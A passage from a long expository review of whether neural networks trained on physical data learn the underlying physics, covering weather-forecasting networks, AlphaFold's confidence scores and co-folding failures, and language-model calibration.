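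If a star suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's laws imply that a planet on a circular orbit would escape, while a network that continued the old orbit would predict that the planet keeps going round. Liu and colleagues' short-context network would also get this wrong, because every star it trained on had the same mass, so it could not learn how the force depends on mass. It may have learned how a star of that mass pulls on a planet, which is only part of Newton's law.

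A network needs to learn little more than this to predict orbits. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic systems, where there is no simple curve to continue but Newton's laws still apply. This is consistent with Zhang, Chen and Chen's theoretical result that training on many tasks, with simpler ones more common, favours learning the true variables. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for gravity.

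### Other networks trained on physics

Larger physics networks are harder to interpret. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald extracted more than 20,000 features from one layer of Walrus, a general-purpose model of fluids and other continuous materials. They studied how the model used these features for shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other, and chose which ones to examine using enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid is swirling. Some features played similar roles in several versions of the flow, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond neatly to the parts into which physicists usually divide such a flow. The model's output was sometimes too spread out or too concentrated, and the researchers linked some of these errors to changes in particular features. They examined only one layer, so other layers could contain a more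 familiar description of the flow.

A network can also do well at a physical task while its model of the physics is poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied AI agents that had learned to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. Some did the task well even though their internal predictions of the future soon became inaccurate. When one of these agents had to plan using those predictions alone, its performance fell sharply, because its other parts had been making up for the bad model.

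Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, tested four models that fill in missing entries in tables of numbers, using tables generated from 316 physical equations. The models generally did better than six standard methods, but mainly at filling in values within the range of the examples. When asked to continue a fading oscillation beyond the data, all four stopped following its rhythm within about half a cycle.

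The models also showed no sign of using physical units, which can greatly simplify a problem. For example, if the period of a small pendulum swing depends only on the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity, the units alone require the period to be a constant times √(length/gravity). The models receive the numbers without the units, and their errors depended on the number of columns in the table, even when using the units would have reduced the problem to fewer quantities.

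The models estimated their uncertainty better when the data contained noise. Three of them give a range for each answer, and a well-calibrated 80% range should contain the true value 80% of the time. With noisy data, the ranges contained it about 80% of the time. With exact data, the ranges were too wide and contained the true value more often than they should, almost always for two of the models. Tenachi and colleagues suggest that this may be because most of these models trained on artificial tables in which every quantity included some random noise, so they learned to expect noise even in exact data.

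## Weather: forecasting what can be predicted and averaging the rest

A planet's next position can be predicted almost exactly from its recent ones, but tomorrow's weather can be predicted much less precisely from today's, because measurements of the atmosphere are incomplete and small errors in them grow. A network trained on weather records therefore learns from outcomes that were partly unpredictable.

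Since the 1950s, forecasters have calculated the weather from physical equations. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and most of their successors contain no such equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the training these networks share. A network f receives the state of the atmosphere x at one time and learns to produce the state a fixed interval later:

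x(t + Δt) = f(x(t)).

The interval Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours, and for longer forecasts the network takes its own output as its next input. The training examples come from about 40 years of reanalysis, usually ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. For Pangu-Weather, the state consists of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure information at 13 levels, plus four quantities near the surface, at points a quarter of a degree apart.

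### The average of two storms

Many of these networks train to reduce squared error. Suppose that a storm will pass either north or south of an island, with equal probability, and that nothing in today's data shows which. The coast it passes will have winds of 20 metres per second, and the other coast will be calm. If the network forecasts a wind of w for the north coast, its expected squared error there is

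½(20 − w)² + ½(0 − w)² = (w − 10)² + 100.

The expected squared error is smallest when w is 10, and the same is true for the south coast. The best forecast is therefore two weak storms, with an expected squared error of 100 on each coast. A forecast of one full storm in the north would be exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 on both coasts the other half, so its expected squared error would be 200 on each coast.

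Ten metres per second is the correct average over many such days, but there is no day when the wind blows at that speed on both coasts. A forecaster who issues warnings at 15 metres per second would never issue one based on this forecast, although each coast has an even chance of a storm. If the network takes the forecast as its next input, it also has to continue from weather that cannot occur, which adds to the same build-up of errors that the orbit networks showed.

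The formula separates signal from noise. Learning can reduce the first term, (w − 10)², to zero, but the second, 100, is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast based on the same data can remove. Averaging over noise did no harm when photographs were randomly mislabelled, because each photograph had one true label to recover. Here either outcome could happen, and a forecast of the average doesn't show what the two outcomes are.

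### Forecasting several futures

Weather centres deal with this problem by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. In the island example, the storm should be in the north in half the forecasts and in the south in the other half. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case, Typhoon Bualoi of 2025. In ECMWF's ensemble a few days ahead, the predicted positions formed separate clusters, which an average position could not represent.

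Newer networks produce ensembles too. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible future state, so different noise gives different weather. FGN, the network behind Google's WeatherNext 2, combines four separately trained networks with learned random disturbances. It trains on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If X and X′ are two members drawn at random from the ensemble and y is what happened, the score is

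CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|.

Lower is better. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. For the north coast, three possible ensembles score as follows:

| Members' wind for the north coast | Storm goes north | Storm goes south | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Half 20, half 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

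A network that trains on this score does best when its ensemble matches the real probabilities.

However, the score treats each place separately. If the members placed a storm on each coast independently, a quarter of them would have two storms and a quarter would have none, yet the ensemble would score just as well. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a generative network for weekly coastal sea levels. The network's forecasts had skill for individual quantities but misrepresented how the uncertain quantities vary together. FGN's training score doesn't guarantee that it avoids this failure, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that, after adjusting for errors in strength, wind and pressure in its cyclones varied together much as they do in ECMWF's own estimates of the weather.

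### Does the spread match the error?

In a well-calibrated ensemble, the members' spread around their average is about as large as the average's typical error. If the ratio of spread to error is below 1, the ensemble is overconfident. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. The physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short range and about 0.88 at five days. Both networks were much better calibrated and more accurate. Three days ahead, FGN's CRPS was 25% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17% lower. Weather services usually correct a physics-based ensemble statistically before they use it, and a standard correction lowered the ECMWF ensemble's CRPS by 14%.

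An ensemble could have a good average ratio even if its spread were the same every day. Wessel and colleagues therefore sorted the forecasts by spread and found that the typical error rose with the spread in about the right proportion. GenCast was slightly overconfident when its spread was large. The spread is a learned estimate of a particular forecast's likely error, which none of the game or map networks produced.

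Calibration can vary within a single system. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports ratios for a learned ensemble that estimates the current weather as well as forecasting it. The ratios for the current weather were 0.43 to 0.68, depending on the variable, which means the ensemble was overconfident. For forecasts a day ahead they were 0.91 to 1.10, so the ensemble was nearly well calibrated.

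Results for tropical cyclones are mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues scored each ensemble on 41 storms from 2025 by the probability it gave to the storm's actual track. FGN beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the storms, and GenCast beat it on 78%. But both networks underestimated the strongest winds for much of the forecast, and their ensembles had calibration errors. Statisticians can correct such errors outside the network. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) describes methods that keep adjusting a forecast's ranges as conditions change, but these methods require the outcomes of earlier forecasts.

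### Disturbing an average atmosphere

A network could score well by matching today's weather to similar days in its training data. To test for something more, Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather situations unlike any real day. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than the weather ever is, and subtracted the network's own drift so that an undisturbed atmosphere would stay still. Then they added a local disturbance. They expected it to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents that. Instead, its effects spread outwards in realistic ways:

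- They created an area of low pressure about five kilometres up but left the air around it undisturbed. The air began to flow inwards and then turned, as the Earth's rotation should make it do. After six hours it was blowing nearly along the lines of equal pressure, as winds outside the tropics normally do.
- Heating the tropical air by a tenth of a degree a day sent waves into both hemispheres over the next 20 days.
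- A disturbance over the western Pacific produced a series of cyclones in the winter atmosphere and much weaker ones in summer.
- A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if it started more than about 5 hectopascals below normal pressure. (Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013.) When they removed all the water vapour, even a strong one died away.

These tests changed the network's input, and its output changed as physics predicts. A network that could only recall whole weather patterns would probably have failed. But Hakim and Masanam judged the results against earlier research rather than running the same tests on a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather had been trained on many hurricanes, so the last test doesn't show whether it could predict one stronger than any it had seen.

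### The missing butterfly effect

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) makes a direct comparison. In physics-based simulations, very small errors grow faster than large ones because thunderstorms amplify them within hours. The errors then spread to larger scales. Improving the measurements therefore helps less and less, and after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns are unpredictable.

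Selz and Craig ran Pangu-Weather and the physics-based model ICON from starting states that differed by about as much as today's measurement errors. After the first day, the differences grew at similar rates in the two models. When they made the starting differences a thousand times smaller, the differences grew explosively within hours in ICON but at nearly the same rate as before in Pangu-Weather. After three days, the variance of the winds across Pangu-Weather's runs was about 100,000 times smaller than across ICON's.

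After an initial drop, this variance grew about ninefold a day in Pangu-Weather. Making the starting errors a thousand times smaller reduces the variance a millionfold, and at that growth rate it takes just over six days to return to its earlier size. If the real atmosphere behaved this way, every thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by another six days, without limit. In their follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six learned models, including GenCast, and none reproduced the effect correctly. In some, small differences grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise. A few behaved differently on another type of processor.

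Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They trained networks of one design on a toy atmosphere with eight slow, large-scale variables and 256 fast, small-scale ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them well but showed no butterfly effect. In networks given complete data, tiny errors grew rapidly, as they should, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

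Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Small differences grew much faster in the version with a one-hour time step than in the version with a 24-hour step. The one-hour version made useful forecasts for 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so an ordinary build-up of errors may explain part of the gap.

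On this account, the networks learn the average effect of small processes on large-scale weather without representing those processes, and so avoid the rapid errors that come with them. The atmosphere they learn is smoother than the real one and can even be simulated backwards in time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict the previous day's weather, and it usefully reconstructed the past for 6.5 days, while its forward-predicting counterpart gave useful forecasts for 9.1 days. Physics-based equations break down almost immediately when run backwards, because processes such as friction destroy the information needed to recover earlier states.

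### Training without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could predict storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained the FourCastNet model on ERA5 after removing every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly the category 3 to 5 cyclones, the strongest on the scale. For comparison, they trained versions on the full data and on data with the same number of other samples removed. They then tested the models on 20 category 5 cyclones from later years.

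The versions whose training data included strong cyclones forecast them fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from each of these versions went below 970 hectopascals, the threshold for category 5. The version trained without strong cyclones never went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet it was about as accurate as the others on global weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

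What the model learned about strong cyclones in one ocean did carry over to another. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one without strong cyclones in the western Pacific and one without those in the North Atlantic. Both predicted that storms would intensify in the region where they had no strong examples, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of 13 Pacific storms, the version without strong Pacific examples did about as well as the one trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but training on them did not make up for a lack of strong tropical cyclones. They get their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones depend on heat from condensing water.

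FourCastNet therefore learned something about strong cyclones that wasn't tied to one place, but it couldn't extrapolate to them from weaker ones. One would expect this from a network that fits each kind of storm separately, as in Freeborn's account of understanding in patches. Even the fully trained version had the wrong balance between wind and pressure near the centres of strong storms. Rare behaviour can also cause errors when the training data are complete. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

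### Record-breaking heat

Newer tests use events that were unprecedented where they happened. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses 162,751 cases from 2020 in which a place was hotter than it had been in that calendar month in any year from 1979 to 2017. It compares Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third network, Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES predicted the records better than all three networks. The more a temperature exceeded the old record, the more the networks underestimated it.

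Wessel and colleagues object that these networks forecast averages, while HRES simulates one possible future. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 degrees and the record is 39. A perfect forecast of the average would be 38 degrees, so it would never predict a record, although the chance of one is a third. Whenever a record occurred, the forecast would be 2 degrees too low.

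Averaging explains why the networks predicted too few records, but not why HRES came closer to the temperatures on record days. On such a day, a simulation that picked one of the three temperatures at random would be wrong by 0, 2 or 4 degrees, with a mean squared error of 6.7, compared with 4 for the average. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the forecasts up and down, which lets a forecast of averages reach more records. HRES still had fewer false alarms than GraphCast for the same share of records caught. But the dispute over these older networks is not settled. Wessel and colleagues cite other studies in which single forecasts from networks contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones after statistical correction.

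For ensembles, the evidence on heat favours the networks. Wessel and colleagues used the same definition of a record, with data from 2022:

| | Physics-based | FGN | GenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.97 | about 0.95 |

The physics-based ensemble underestimated the probability of records, while the networks estimated it about right. Statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. The networks' lead depends partly on the data used to check the forecasts. They were clearly ahead when checked against ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, but the physics-based ensemble predicted records better in some tests against ERA5. The networks' lead was smaller at 5,778 weather stations,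 where 50–52% of records were hotter than every member of their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. These results cover only one variable in one year.

### Does uncertainty rise when the weather is new?

Sun and colleagues used 51 starting states and five separately trained copies of the network to produce a spread of forecasts from a version of FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones. None of the forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed. The spread did not increase enough to be useful, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were unreliable. However, FourCastNet is trained to make a single forecast, and its training does not reward an accurate spread.

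GenCast and FGN do learn to represent uncertainty, and their probabilities for record heat were reliable on average. Zhang and colleagues had expected such networks to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same historical data, and Physics World reports that the team is now testing them. But a record for one place and month may resemble heat elsewhere in the training data, just as a Pacific cyclone resembles an Atlantic one. Good calibration on records therefore doesn't show that the spread of the forecasts widens for weather unlike any in the training data.

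A direct test would be to retrain one of these networks without strong cyclones and check whether its ensemble widens when it has to forecast one, but none of these studies did that. The training gives little reason to expect a wider spread, because CRPS rewards an ensemble for matching the range of outcomes in the training data, and those data contain no examples of the network's errors on a kind of storm that was left out.

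## Proteins: a network that estimates its own error

A weather ensemble estimates error indirectly, from the spread of its forecasts. AlphaFold, a family of networks that Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, estimates its error directly, using a part trained to predict the error in the rest of the network's output.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and it folds up in the cell. Measuring its folded shape by experiment can be slow and expensive, but reading its sequence, the order of its amino acids, is easy. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence, and its leaders, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. It relies on the lined-up sequences of related proteins. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, because evolution favours changes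 that preserve the fit. Positions that mutate together are therefore probably close in space.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. These include ligands, the small molecules (many of them drugs) that bind to a protein. Models that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together are called co-folding models.

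### A score for every amino acid

AlphaFold's main confidence score is called pLDDT, and it is a prediction of another score, the LDDT. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) describes how both work. To calculate the LDDT, a program takes all the pairs of atoms that are near each other in the true structure and checks how many of those distances the prediction gets right, to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.) The score is the average of the four fractions. Suppose that an amino acid has 20 such distances, and that the prediction gets 8 of them right to within 0.5 ångströms, 12 to within 1, 16 to within 2 and all 20 to within 4. Then

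LDDT = ¼ (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) = 0.7,

or 70 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

During training the true structure is known, so the program can calculate the real LDDT of each prediction. A small extra part of the network, the confidence head, receives the 384 numbers that AlphaFold has computed for each amino acid and learns to predict that score. When AlphaFold predicts an unknown structure, the head's output is the pLDDT. A pLDDT of 70 therefore means that the expected LDDT is 70, not that the prediction has a 70% chance of being right. As a rule of thumb, above 70 the backbone of the chain is usually correct, and above 90 the side chains that stick out from it usually are too. Below 50, the predicted shape gives very little information about the real one.

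Because the score is local, it can miss large errors. If a protein has two rigid halves joined by a hinge, AlphaFold could predict each half perfectly and still get the angle between them wrong. DeepMind (2021) therefore developed a second confidence measure, the predicted aligned error, which estimates how far out of place one amino acid would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up at another. For the hinged protein, this error should be low within each half and high between the halves.

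pLDDT works well on ordinary proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) compares it with the real score on 10,215 protein chains (2.8 million amino acids) from outside the training data and reports that it is well calibrated. Confidence scores are less useful for choosing between similar answers. AlphaFold 3 normally produces five candidate structures and ranks them. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested it on 100 proteins unlike those in its training data and found that it ranked the most accurate candidate first only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The wrong choice usually made little difference. The average loss was about 0.01 in TM-score, which measures the similarity of two overall shapes from 0 to 1.

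### Recognising a good shape

In principle, a protein's sequence should be enough to predict its shape, because proteins generally fold into the shape with the lowest free energy. Rosetta, an older program, searches for that shape using an energy formula that people designed. But a protein has so many possible shapes that the search would be difficult even with a perfect formula.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 had learned an energy function and needed evolutionary data mainly to guide its search. By "energy" they meant a function whose value is best near the true shape and generally tracks how likely a shape is, not a literal physical energy.

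They tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate shapes, or decoys, of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy at a time, putting the decoy in the input normally used for the known structure of a related protein, and withheld all evolutionary data. They then multiplied AlphaFold's pLDDT by its estimate of overall accuracy and by the similarity between the decoy and the structure AlphaFold returned, which lowered the result if AlphaFold had changed the decoy a lot.

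Ranking the decoys by this number gave an average correlation of 0.925 with their true ranking, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's energy formula and 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for judging structures. But without a decoy or evolutionary data, AlphaFold's own predictions had an average TM-score of only 0.408, and a score below 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is wrong. So AlphaFold could identify good shapes for proteins whose shape it couldn't find. Roney and Ovchinnikov also used one copy of AlphaFold to propose shapes and another to score them. This clearly improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins, as one would expect if the search was what limited AlphaFold. A commentary by APS Physics emphasised that AlphaFold had learned an energy potential without being trained to.

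This is good evidence that the network learned something general about how sequences relate to shapes. But the experiment varied the shapes and kept the sequences natural, so a network that had learned what natural proteins look like might do well even if it couldn't predict what would happen to an unnatural one. The score also showed an early problem. AlphaFold was overconfident in decoys that carried the target protein's sequence, so the researchers had to blank out the decoys' sequences. Perhaps the network had learned in training that a known structure with a matching sequence is nearly always right.

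### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed the sequences instead. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Positively charged amino acids in the binding site hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touched the ATP, in three different ways, and used four co-folding models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) to predict the result. They also ran detailed physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

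| Replacement amino acids | ATP bound in the simulation | Where the models placed ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the site |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | In the site, in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0% | Entirely in the site in two models, shifted in the others |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | In the site, in much the same position |

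The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay. The last two rows are much stronger evidence against them. Some predictions even had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but memorising that complex can't fully explain the result, because three of the four models did the same with a drug-like molecule bound to MEK1, a protein that was not in their training data. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites in 285 other complexes. AlphaFold 3 left the ligand in the same place in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly.

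The models did respond to some changes. As Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the site, though in simulations it left after the first replacement. In another protein, they blocked the hydrogen bonds of a glucose molecule one at a time. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first change. They count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the glucose was still bound 81% of the time after that change.

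One likely cause is the list of related proteins. A database search with the altered sequence will probably find the same relatives, which leaves much of the input unchanged. In their replies to reviewers, though, the researchers point out that Chai-1 made the same mistakes without such a list.

The confidence score did fall, according to one of the reviewers in the published *Peer Review File*. The ligand's pLDDT was above 90 in the original complexes and below 90 in the altered ones, and the reviewer objected that it was meaningless to criticise predictions the model had marked as unreliable. Masters and colleagues answered that a threshold of 90 would reject nearly everything. AlphaFold 3 got about 80% of the 285 unaltered complexes right, but fewer than 5% reached that threshold. A threshold of 80 accepted too many wrong predictions. Among complexes above it, AlphaFold 3 put the ligand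 in its original position 78% of the time when the site was intact, and still did so 42–52% of the time when it was disrupted. The score fell when the site was disrupted, but too little for someone looking at a single prediction to tell that it was unreliable.

Another reviewer found the failures unsurprising, because the models were designed for proteins and ligands that are known to bind. That is a fair defence of the predicted positions, since a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere. It also makes the confidence score more important, because only a low score in the output can indicate that the ligand doesn't belong there.

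Nobody has tested these altered proteins in a laboratory, and faster physical methods also performed poorly on them. A quick energy calculation on the predicted structures indicated that ATP would bind more tightly in the site full of phenylalanine than in the original.

### Proteins with 40% of their sequence changed

Feldman and colleagues did something similar to whole proteins. They took 200 that were not in AlphaFold 3's training data and replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids, choosing the substitutions expected to do the most damage. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the original fold for single-chain proteins. They also mutated 15 proteins known to switch between two folds, concentrating on the regions responsible for the switch, and the predictions again changed little.

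AlphaFold 3's overall ranking score fell slowly as more amino acids were replaced. It averaged 0.73 with 5% replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced, still above the common 0.6 threshold for high confidence, and became low only at 40%. Deletions had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.48 when 10% of the amino acids were removed. ESMFold, a network that uses a single sequence without a list of relatives, changed its predicted shapes much sooner. This again suggests that the relatives stabilize AlphaFold's prediction, although the two networks differ in other ways and the true shapes of the mutants are unknown.

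For single-chain proteins, the ranking score was also higher when the training data contained a protein of similar shape, with a correlation of 0.39. Feldman and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence partly measures familiarity. A well-calibrated score should be higher for familiar shapes if the network is more accurate on them. But scoring by familiarity is a fault when the input looks familiar and the right answer has changed, as in the mutated proteins.

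### Far from any known complex

Altered proteins are artificial, but new drugs also differ from the data co-folding models were trained on. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoffs of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model, Protenix. They measured how closely each complex's binding pocket and ligand position resembled those of a complex in the training data. Predictions were less accurate for less similar complexes. IPT's *Co-Folding Models* puts the success rate at about 20% for the most novel ligand positions.

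The unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder, since a conventional docking program given the protein's true shape placed ligands about equally well at every level of similarity. For complexes very similar to known ones, copying the ligand's position from the closest training example was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3. The models did better on unfamiliar complexes when the ligand occurs in many different proteins, so variety in the data helped here as it had for the taxi routes. They also usually predicted the protein itself well. Models can learn how proteins fold from billions of sequences produced by evolution, but there is no comparable record for drugs.

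The confidence scores held up better than one might expect. Škrinjar and colleagues used them to sort predictions into right and wrong, with equal numbers of each at every level of similarity. Boltz-1's score was correct 70–90% of the time and the others' less than 75%, with no clear decline on unfamiliar complexes. In practice, however, right and wrong predictions are not equally common. Suppose a score accepts 75% of right predictions and rejects 75% of wrong ones:

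| | Familiar complexes | Unfamiliar complexes |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions out of 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Right predictions accepted | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 5 | 20 |
| Accepted predictions that are right | 92% | 43% |

The score sorts predictions equally well in both columns, but in the second column most of the predictions that score high enough to be accepted are wrong. A user who learned to trust the score on familiar complexes would be misled there.

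### What developers have changed

According to Škrinjar and colleagues, Protenix is the only one of these four models whose developers list memorisation as an expected limitation. A newer version of Boltz-1, Boltz-1x, uses physical rules to steer the atoms as it generates a structure, which removes most of the overlaps but doesn't make it more accurate on unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2 trained on almost two more years of experimental structures, but it didn't clearly improve on unfamiliar complexes either. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, reports that a newer model, Pearl, improved significantly when it also received known structures relevant to the task. Adding these structures is useful for a company working on one protein, but it helps by making the case more familiar to the model.

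The design of the networks may be part of the problem. *Boltz-1 as a force field* (2026) reports that Boltz-1 encodes the distances between atoms in a way that makes energies hard to learn, and that a simple change helps significantly. The orbit networks had a similar problem with distances. Some evidence suggests that existing models do contain useful physics. *AlphaFold3, a Secret Sauce for Predicting Mutational Effects on Protein-Protein Interactions* (Lu et al., 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3 adds information to other methods for predicting how mutations affect the binding of two proteins, and suggests that the model has learned a smooth version of the energy landscape that lacks atomic detail.

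AlphaFold 3 also introduced a new kind of error. It sometimes predicts a fixed shape for stretches of protein that have none. Like the weather network GenCast, it produces its output by refining random noise, and it can remove real disorder as if it were noise. The confidence score usually reveals the error. The review *AlphaFold 3* (2025) notes that these regions often have a pLDDT well below 50. *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly* (2025) recounts that Abramson and colleagues strongly reduced the problem by also training the network on disordered proteins.

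### Shared blind spots

The confidence score was therefore a clear warning of invented structure but a much weaker warning of ruined binding sites. A likely reason is that the confidence head is trained on the same experimental structures as the rest of the network. Those structures include many regions that AlphaFold predicts badly, so the head can learn what usually goes with a bad prediction. But almost all of them come from stable, natural proteins and from ligands that did bind. Hardly any show a familiar-looking protein that has lost its fold or its ligand, so training does little to teach the head to lower the score in those cases.

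The head also depends on numbers that the rest of the network computes. If those numbers barely change when someone ruins a binding site, neither the predicted position nor the score can change much. Such an error estimate can be well calibrated on average and still fail on the same inputs as the prediction, because testing calibration on held-out proteins only covers the kinds of error the network makes on those proteins.

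Checks from outside the network don't have this limitation. Masters and colleagues recommend counting overlapping atoms, which is quick, and running physical simulations, which are slow but caught the cases that the confidence score missed. Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing AlphaFold 3's prediction with ESMFold's. They also suggest training future models on damaged and misfolded proteins. Disagreement between the two networks would be a useful warning, but agreement would be less reassuring because both learned from many of the same experimental structures.

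## What a language model registers about its own errors

DeepMind trained a separate part of AlphaFold to predict the model's errors. Language models usually have no such part, so researchers have looked for the same information in the models' probabilities, activations and answers to questions about themselves.

Three claims about a language model's errors are easy to confuse. The first is that the model's activations differ between right and wrong answers, so an outside probe can tell them apart. The second is that this difference affects what the model writes, for example by making it decline to answer. The third is that the model can report the difference accurately when asked. The first can be true without the second. When Qwen3-4B added long numbers, a probe could usually tell its wrong digits from its right ones, but the model still wrote the wrong digits.

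### Calibration, and what later training did to it

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated.

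Next-token training encourages calibration, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The training error for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose that a model gives 90% to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Its average error on a yes-or-no question is then

0.7 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.76.

If it gave those answers 70% instead, the average would be 0.61, so training pushes the probabilities towards the true frequencies.

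Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always gives its answer a probability of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer gets a higher confidence than every wrong one.

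Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it its answer, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True". On trivia, arithmetic and programming, answers given a probability above 50% were more accurate than the rest. The models judged their answers better when they first saw many of their other attempts at the same question.

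In another experiment, the researchers added an output to the model, similar to AlphaFold's confidence head, and trained it to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. After training only on trivia, this output still helped identify which arithmetic and programming problems the model could solve, but its probabilities on those problems were poorly calibrated. It may also have learned how hard questions are in general rather than what this particular model can answer. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

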